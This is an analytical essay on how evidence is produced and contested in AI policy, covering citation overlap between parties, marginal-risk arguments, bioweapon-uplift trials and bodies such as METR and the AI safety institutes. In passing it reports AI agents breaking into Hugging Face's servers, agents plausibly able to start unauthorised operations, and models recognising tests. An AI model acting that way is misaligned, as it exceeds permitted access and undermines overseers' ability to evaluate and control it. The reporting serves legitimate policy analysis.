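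Tran and colleagues mention a study of comments on US tobacco rules, which found that opponents relied more than supporters on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest. A researcher could likewise sort the comments in an AI docket by position and compare their sources, preferably without knowing which organisation wrote each comment. The researcher could then check a sample of the citations against the sources.

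### How rarely Republicans and Democrats cite the same science

In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang compared the science cited by the two sides of US party politics. They examined 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 left- or right-leaning think tanks, all dated from 1995 to 2021. The documents contain about 424,000 references to scientific papers. Only 5 to 6% of the cited science was cited by both sides.

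That sounds alarming, but some of it is unavoidable, because a paper with only one citation can't have citations from both sides. The researchers therefore worked out how much overlap there would be if party made no difference, by shuffling the party labels while keeping the number of citations the same. The idea is easiest to see for a paper with n citations. If a share d of all citations comes from Democrats, the chance that both parties cite the paper is roughly

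1 − dⁿ − (1 − d)ⁿ

If each side accounts for half of the citations, the chance that both cite a given paper is 0% for a paper with one citation, 50% with two and 75% with three. Shuffling the labels in the real data produced an overlap of 12 to 13%, about twice the actual figure. Among papers with at least two citations from Congress, 31.1% were cited by both parties, compared with an expected 58.7%. For think tanks, the figures were 20.5% and 50.6%.

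Because the parties also work on different subjects, the researchers compared documents with nearly identical titles, and the gap remained. One pair was about the minimum wage. The left-leaning Urban Institute cited research on who gains from a higher minimum, and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited research on how many jobs it eliminates. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both documents.

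The theory of competing advocates makes this low overlap less worrying in one respect. If each side supplies the studies that the other leaves out, a legislator who reads both documents learns about both wages and jobs. Low overlap does harm when the legislator reads only one, which may happen often because the party in control of a committee shapes what the committee hears. When control of a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, its documents contained an average of 196 more citations to science over the next two years.

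But competition should also lead advocates to attack each other's evidence, and the low overlap in their citations suggests that they seldom do. The overlap figures include hostile citations as well as friendly ones. As Furnas said in Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science?* (2026), one side may cite a paper favourably and the other unfavourably. If the Employment Policies Institute had tried to rebut the Urban Institute's sources one by one, the two documents would have shared many more papers, and a legislator who read both would have known which studies had survived criticism.

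Democrats also cited more science overall. Documents from committees they controlled were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite any as those from Republican-controlled committees, and documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely as those from right-leaning ones. In a survey by Furnas and colleagues of about 3,500 people who work in or around government, 96.0% of Democrats and 63.7% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Distrust may explain some of the gap. But scientists are mostly Democrats and may study questions that interest Democratic politicians, which would leave Republicans with less to cite. The researchers note that citing less science doesn't mean using less evidence. They also left out centrist think tanks, so the gap across all think tanks is probably smaller.

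Furnas and Wang (2026) found in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* that both sides cited 6.70% of the papers, compared with 14.08% expected by chance. These shared papers were common in subjects such as drug prices and public finance, and scarce in subjects such as race, inequality and the environment. In computer science, the field closest to AI, the overlap was only 20 to 25% of what chance would produce, compared with about half in economics and energy research.

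None of these data are about AI policy, and they end in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. Party also doesn't reliably predict which side someone takes in AI policy, since there were Republicans and Democrats on both sides of the fight over preemption, so we can't assume that risk-focused and acceleration-focused groups share as few sources as the parties do. We also can't attribute the low overlap between the parties to recent political hostility, because the overlap stayed fairly stable throughout the period.

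The findings suggest why shared evidence may be unusually scarce in AI. Furnas and Wang found that papers cited by both parties are more influential among scientists than those cited by only one. They also tend to be older and are less likely to be preprints, even when compared with papers on similar topics. In the earlier study, preprints made up less than 4% of the papers that only one side cited, for both Congress and think tanks. In the comments on AI, they made up 41.9% of research citations. The two figures count slightly different things, but the gap is very large. If both sides usually accept a paper only after other scientists have spent years testing it, much of the research on current AI models will be too new for both sides to accept when legislators need it.

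## How much proof should regulators require, and how have the camps fought over it?

Legislators rarely have settled research on the newest AI models, so they must either act on incomplete evidence or wait for more. Since the fight over SB 1047, opponents of new rules have often argued for waiting by calling for "evidence-based AI policy". Few people object to using evidence, but there is disagreement about how much a government needs before it makes a rule and who should have to produce it.

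### The demand for marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk an AI model adds beyond that of existing tools. If a chatbot writes a scam email that a criminal could have copied from a website, the marginal risk is small. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied the idea to open models and found that most earlier studies of misuse had not clearly measured marginal risk.

Five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 17 academics applied the idea to AI policy in general. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), they wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". The group included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worried that speculative disasters would distract Congress from present harms. The group also wanted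 developers to be more open and expected much riskier models to appear soon.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, welcomed the academics' involvement. That December, he said that a venture capitalist is clearly biased and "should not drive the conversation" (Fortune, 2024), though he had done so during the fight over SB 1047. Days later, his *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) cited the academics in support of his own test, which was that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems".

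Casado's test was stricter than the academics'. They wanted strong evidence before highly committal policy, while he wanted it before any new kind of rule. He also defined marginal risk as "a new class of risk" that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy". If AI doubled the number of successful scams, the academics would call that a large marginal risk, but Casado might not count it because scams aren't new.

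He was less strict about claims he agreed with. He writes that "AI appears to be tremendously safe", but also that nobody yet understands its marginal risks. His examples are self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and two fears he thinks proved exaggerated: that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election. A regulator can learn little from these examples about a far more capable model.

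How much proof a government needs should depend on what the rule costs. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A ban that costs $10 billion and halves the risk is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%, because half of 2% of $1 trillion is $10 billion. A reporting rule that costs $100 million and cuts the risk by a twentieth is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.2%. A regulator who demanded the same proof for both would reject some worthwhile cheap rules.

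### The case against waiting

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that waiting for evidence can stop it from appearing. Companies know things about their models that outsiders don't, and they choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

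Some harms are also hard to measure. A developer can train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements, but subtler prejudices remain in how it describes people. A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers too ready to ignore warnings. A regulator who relies only on existing evidence will therefore tend to overlook risks that are hard to measure, have no precedent or would embarrass the companies that could study them.

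Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce information. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

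This is a good answer to Casado, but some of the 15 measures are more expensive than the argument implies. Casper and colleagues call the harm from a little unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which may be true of registering a model. An outside risk assessment costs much more, and another measure could expose a developer to large damages by letting courts compare its safety documents with its competitors'. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do many of these things voluntarily.

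### How good is the comparison with tobacco?

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They print three quotations without names and ask readers to guess the speakers. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047. The quotations sound alike, but that doesn't show whether Lofgren was stalling, because people who sincerely want more evidence use the same words.

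The comparison with tobacco works better for research funding. Tobacco companies paid for studies that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. A study cited by Casper and colleagues found that a large majority of the computer science academics it examined had taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. Five of the 17 academics behind the 2024 statement had company ties that it didn't disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. A legislator would have wanted to know about these ties, even though they don't make the statement wrong.

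But tobacco companies were disputing evidence of deaths that had already happened. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer. No AI catastrophe has happened, so people who ask for evidence that one is likely aren't ignoring a similar record of deaths. Climate change is a closer match, because scientists predicted much of the damage before they could detect it. However, they had a well-tested physical theory of how carbon dioxide warms the planet, and nobody has a comparable theory of AI risk.

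The industries have also behaved differently. In 2023 Anthropic warned Congress, in effect, that its future products might help someone kill huge numbers of people, whereas tobacco companies gave Congress no such warning about theirs. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings were right: tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Their list is as selective as the acceleration-focused groups' lists of false alarms.

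The tobacco analogy fits present harms better than it fits catastrophe. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem". Discrimination is already happening and researchers can measure it, so dismissing the evidence for it is much closer to what tobacco companies did than doubting a future catastrophe is.

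### Making evidence arrive sooner

In July 2025, Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors proposed a middle position in the journal Science, which the university described in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). They thought policy should speed up the production of evidence, so that governments need not choose between guessing and waiting. They wanted governments to:

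- encourage developers to test models before release, with help from outsiders;
- make large AI companies tell the public more about their safety practices;
- monitor the harm that models do after release;
- protect researchers from bans and lawsuits if they break a model's safeguards in good faith to study it.

They also suggested deciding in advance how to respond to particular findings. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous might still agree on what to do if a specific test shows that it has.

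All 17 academics behind the 2024 statement signed the new paper, but it no longer demanded "a high evidentiary standard". It warned that people had sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, as with tobacco and fossil fuels, and cited Casper and colleagues, who had thanked two of its authors, Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussions. It also listed many of the authors' company ties. The journal might have required those disclosures anyway, but the new warning and the citation suggest that the criticism had some effect.

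California had already moved in this direction. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the experts Newsom appointed after his veto, counted prediction and modelling as evidence, as well as observed harm. Andreessen Horowitz still objected to SB 53, the disclosure law that followed, because a state was regulating AI development, so the firm's objections to new rules were not only about evidence.

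### The warnings of 2023

The claim that AI could help people without scientific training make biological weapons shows how the demand for evidence works in practice. In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee about a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). The study found that the models of the time could supply some of the expert knowledge an attacker would need, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei warned that within two to three years AI systems might "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers added safeguards, and he asked Congress to require safety tests before release.

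Amodei described the findings only in general terms and offered senators private briefings. Secrecy makes sense if the details could help an attacker, but it meant outsiders couldn't check the study. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* repeated the forecast but left out the condition about safeguards.

Risk-focused researchers used such findings in the argument over open-source AI. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish openly, at least at first, partly because they could help with biological weapons. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay from late 2023, examined that paper's citations on biological risk and concluded that they rested on Anthropic's unpublished data and an experiment "without a control group", and so gave only "an illusion of evidence".

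The missing control group was a serious flaw, because an experiment that tests only chatbot users can't measure marginal risk. Suppose 10 out of 20 people complete a dangerous task with a chatbot's help, and nine out of 20 complete it with an ordinary search engine. The chatbot has made very little difference, but the first result would look alarming on its own.

One of the researchers whose work the essay criticised replied that an internet-only group would have made their study much more rigorous. The team had considered one and decided against it. The researcher accepted that the study did not show that existing open models significantly increased the risk, but still thought that future ones would. The essay also exaggerated, describing the policy paper as a call to ban powerful open models. The paper had recommended holding back a model only if the danger outweighed the benefits, and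 said this need not be permanent.

### RAND adds a comparison

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) supplied the missing comparison between planning with and without AI. RAND gave 12 teams of three researchers seven weeks to plan a fictional attack, with three teams working on each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two AI models from summer 2023. Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for its biology and for its practicality. RAND multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so a plan had to do well on both to get a high combined score.

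The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and the internet-only teams 3.52, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to work. RAND concluded that the models could not usefully help plan such an attack, but it did not measure how far short they fell.

Twelve teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect. RAND's figures are compatible with AI making a plan about 1.2 points worse or 0.8 points better. Differences between teams seemed to matter more than access to AI. One of the models also refused many detailed questions, so the exercise was partly a test of its safeguards. The result is therefore less reassuring about open models, whose safeguards users can remove.

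Open Philanthropy had funded RAND's work on AI and biological risks, and RAND's chief executive had raised concerns about such risks in the Senate. If the funding or his views had determined the result, RAND would probably have reported something more alarming.

### A trial with 153 novices

RAND tested only planning, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped people do the physical work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a field related to biology. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and were trained only in safety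 and in how to use AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had access to AI.

The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

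| Study | Models tested | Internet-only comparison? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's testimony | First half of 2023 | None described | Some expert steps, unreliably |
| Mouton and colleagues | Summer 2023 | Yes, 12 teams | 3.30 out of 9 with AI, 3.52 without |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Yes, 153 people | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |

Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Participants with AI got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis of all the tasks, which the researchers planned only after seeing the results, suggested AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would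 make AI a hindrance, to 2.62 times.

Opponents of new rules can fairly point out that the best AI of mid-2025, with its filters off, did not significantly increase the success rate, while people worried about AI can point to the participants' progress through the steps. The results also did not match the predictions of specialists and experienced forecasters, who had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to succeed.

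The trial also partly tests Amodei's forecast, because it began almost two years after his testimony. In mid-2025, AI was not supplying "all the missing pieces" to novices in a laboratory. But his forecast extended another year, and the trial did not test whether AI helps trained biologists. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

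The trial also shows why written tests can mislead. Transformer describes a laboratory troubleshooting exam on which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Participants in the trial had access to o3 but didn't always know what to ask it or whether to believe its answers.

### What developers concluded in 2026

By the time the trial's results appeared, AI companies had become more worried. Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with the stricter of the two safeguard levels it had defined. The company did not think the model needed the next level, but admitted it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". Models were also getting better at recognising tests, so a good result might not show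 how they would behave with a real attacker.

Anthropic was still using two thresholds that autumn, a lower one for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

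No published trial has compared these newer models with the internet in the same way. RAND and Hong et al. each published about six months after their experiments, and companies had released better models in the meantime. A finding that AI adds little risk can therefore be out of date by the time a legislator reads it. A finding that AI adds a lot of risk would last longer, because better models would probably add at least as much unless society's defences also improved.

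### Did the argument improve the studies or change anyone's mind?

The studies clearly improved between 2023 and 2026, but it is hard to credit critics for this. *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, an online discussion of the disputed research, shows that RAND was already writing up its exercise on 10 November 2023. The exercise took seven weeks, so RAND had almost certainly chosen its internet-only comparison before the essay *Propaganda or Science* appeared. That essay also came from an online community where many people worry about AI risk, so it was not simply an attack from the opposing camp.

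Hong and colleagues say they ran their trial because scores on written tests might not predict what people can do in a laboratory. Years of argument about marginal risk may have made an internet-only control group seem essential, but medical researchers use control groups routinely and might have suggested one anyway. The clearest evidence that criticism helped is the reply from the researcher whose study had no control group, who said the discussion would inform the team's future work and that they were considering adding an internet-only group afterwards.

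Casado had called for "real, thorough research on marginal risk", but his side does not seem to have paid for this trial. Two of its funders had seats on its advisory board: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks. The researchers consulted funders about parts of the design but did not give them control over it.

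Few of the main participants changed their position. Casado's article didn't mention RAND's report, which had come out 11 months earlier and was some of the best evidence for his view. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) still argued for a focus on marginal risk the following August. In early 2026 Amodei was still warning that AI could give dangerous abilities to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". But some people worried about AI did publicise results that weakened their case. One shared RAND's report partly because they had helped spread the earlier warnings in an effective altruism newsletter.

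Casado didn't say in his article how large a marginal risk would justify a new rule, and Amodei didn't say in his testimony what result would have led him to withdraw his warning. Under the proposal in Science to agree on responses in advance, both would have had to choose a number. For example, a government could have announced before the 2025 trial that it would require outside testing if AI tripled novices' odds of success. The trial had only about a 73% chance of detecting an effect that large, so the government would also have needed to pay for a larger trial.

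## What has the conflict done to bodies meant to supply neutral evidence?

Agreeing in advance on what result would justify a new rule helps only if both camps trust whoever runs the test. Governments and donors have set up several bodies that might earn that trust, and the table covers the main ones.

| Body | Who chose its members | Who pays | Main official use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's expert group | Governor Newsom | Its authors worked mainly for Berkeley, Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment | SB 53 |
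| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominated the advisory panel | The UK government hosts its staff | Background for international summits |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | UK government, about $80 million a year | Testing models for ministers |
| US centre, now called CAISSI | Commerce Department | US government, $10 million a year | Voluntary tests with developers |
| METR | METR itself | Donors, plus a small EU contract | Reviews of companies' risk reports |

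### California's expert group

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three people to lead a group on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had opposed the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs. Supporters of the bill could reasonably have expected the group to recommend very little.

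The full list of authors was more mixed. It included Deborah Raji, who had criticised Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington, and Dawn Song, who had written with Hinton and Bengio about extreme risks from AI. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and released the final version on 17 June, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech (2025) describes. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI, published its reply as *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*.

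The group took no position on any particular bill, which made its advice easier for both camps to accept. In the *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for disclosure about AI, welcomed the advice as a step forward. Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the advice. Bommasani and colleagues' recommendations also informed the law's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Andreessen Horowitz still objected to the law, but not to the experts' evidence.

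The experts, whose motto was "trust but verify", recommended outside assessment of companies' safety claims, but SB 53 doesn't require an audit. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect how little the law required. Newsom's choice of leaders for the group probably helped too, because opponents of SB 1047 would have found it hard to dismiss a group led by one of the bill's best-known critics.

### The International AI Safety Report

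The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned a regular review of the science, and the British government chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. For the second edition, 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that more than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. Bengio's arrangement prevents diplomats from changing the text, but it also makes the findings easier for governments to ignore, since none of them has agreed to the wording.

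The authors make no specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, 2026). Their best-known contribution to the argument about proof is the "evidence dilemma", which One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises for general readers. A government that acts early may impose a rule that turns out to be useless, but one that waits for better evidence may face the danger before it has that evidence.

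Which mistake is worse depends partly on how fast AI improves compared with how long a study takes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, a rule that would prevent it costs $10 billion a year, and a study will settle the question in one year. If the danger is real, there is a 20% chance that it causes a $1 trillion disaster before the study is finished. Waiting then has an expected cost of $20 billion (0.1 × 0.2 × $1 trillion), so acting now is better. If AI is improving more slowly and the chance of a disaster that year is only 5%, the expected cost of waiting falls to $5 billion, so waiting is better. Two people can accept everything in Bengio's review about current models and still disagree about which case we are in.

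PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* announced that the findings would inform the summit India hosted that February. The report's first edition had informed a summit in Paris. Informing a summit is a much looser connection to a decision than the California group had to SB 53.

Bengio told Time magazine that the United States had backed the first edition of the review but declined to back the second. This means the government with the most power over leading AI companies no longer treats the review as a shared basis for discussion, though its refusal doesn't refute anything in the review.

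Acceleration-focused groups also have reason to be wary of the report's chair, Bengio. He signed the 2023 pause letter and endorsed SB 1047, and his research organisation, LawZero, has received money from the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. He can't dictate what 100 other experts write, but as chair he influences what they work on. Present-harms groups could object more specifically that the second edition, which concentrates on "emerging risks", lacks the first edition's sections on bias and privacy.

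### The government institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both renamed them in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks such as crime and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

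Both bodies kept testing models after they were renamed. The British institute kept its work on dangerous abilities and dropped a subject that mattered mainly to present-harms groups. The American centre published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that September, which suited an administration worried about competition with China. Both governments still wanted to know whether AI could help someone build a weapon, so the argument over catastrophe had not made that research politically impossible.

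The American centre has since become much weaker. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News, that the Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting director since. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

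Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. Critics worry that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please technology companies. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

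There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. The missing reports are still a real loss, whatever the reason, because legislators can't do anything with unpublished test results, not even dispute those that seem biased. The White House has also withheld the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't check what the tests are supposed to cover.

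OpenAI, whose president is one of the acceleration-focused camp's biggest donors, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so it would be too simple to blame that camp for all this.

### What METR can see and what it can publish

METR, the non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, depends on companies for access but not for cash. It lists Pew, Packard, a Longview fund and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and also advises the EU's AI Office under a small contract. However, it heavily uses AI models that the companies let it run for free.

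In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. The companies could not veto publication, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But METR had promised that a company could leave without any announcement before approving the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

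METR also admits that its need for good relationships affected its judgement. It was reluctant to challenge companies' cuts, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant. That may have been reasonable in each case, but a reader of the summary pointed out the wider problem that METR needs the companies more than they need it.

The problem was more obvious that autumn, when METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The evaluators saw internal data on training and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to help from AI.

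METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason if you fear a race to build more powerful AI, but a company that simply hoped to stay ahead would want the same redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both kinds of reason for keeping information private, saying that some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

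The redactions matter because the public evidence is consistent with very different rates of progress. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. A year's progress at the old pace would take about 11 months at 1.1 times that pace and about four months at 2.9 times. A legislator deciding whether to make developers wait between models would have to rely on METR's judgment about which figure is closer to the truth.

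Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned about this six weeks earlier in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that society can't develop safety standards from judgements that outsiders can't examine, particularly when the science of losing control of AI is so immature. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise asks for verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions.

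Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted METR's findings and praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but wanted Congress to subpoena the rest of the evidence. That looks like a sensible answer to Anthropic's stated worry, because a committee can read evidence in private without handing it to rival developers.

Even with the redactions, METR told the public something Anthropic had not. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research substantially, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

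METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended share-sale filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed, so METR may have influenced the decision but can't be said to have caused it.

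### Subpoenas and dismissals

In 2025 OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. As part of the case, it subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered one of the subpoenas to his home at dinnertime that August. It demanded his private messages about SB 53, a bill OpenAI was then trying to influence.

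Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was involved. Encode denied that Musk was involved. An organisation that joins a court case can expect some questions about its funding, but Kwon's explanation doesn't show why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

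Small organisations had to spend time and get legal help to deal with the subpoenas. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, which was also subpoenaed, said that insurers had refused to cover his group afterwards. But Encode refused to hand over the messages and kept campaigning, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. Nobody has shown whether the subpoenas frightened other critics into silence.

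In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers who supplied evidence from inside the company. They published a letter disputing the decision. OpenAI answered that they had committed a "breach of trust" and broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

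Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

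Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to send. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers disclosed, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was a reasonable response. The dismissals didn't suppress METR's findings about the break-in, which had already come out in late August.

The safety researchers fired by OpenAI wrote that the company's messages about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The researchers know those colleagues, so their account deserves some weight, but they are also one side of the dispute. METR could provide better evidence by reporting whether OpenAI's staff answer its questions less freely than they did in August.

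### Pressure from the risk-focused side

Risk-focused donors and officials can also influence evidence, and some critics think METR is an example. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

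Gyges also traces money from risk-focused funders to METR. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy had supported, and later received $10 million from a RAND programme that Open Philanthropy had also funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that this cannot be proved.

The objections about staffing and legal power are convincing, and METR's own account of its dealings with companies supports them. It is less clear that the money or the friendships have changed METR's findings. In May 2026, METR wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey (METR, 2026). In a 2025 METR trial, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, and people who doubted rapid AI progress cited the result for months. Mowshowitz notes that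 METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic either.

Open Philanthropy has rewarded some of its critics. In 2023 it held an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top two prizes to sceptical essays. One argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon, and the other that human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly escape control. The prizes count against the idea that Open Philanthropy pays only for alarming conclusions, though they don't show how it treats sceptics who apply for long-term funding.

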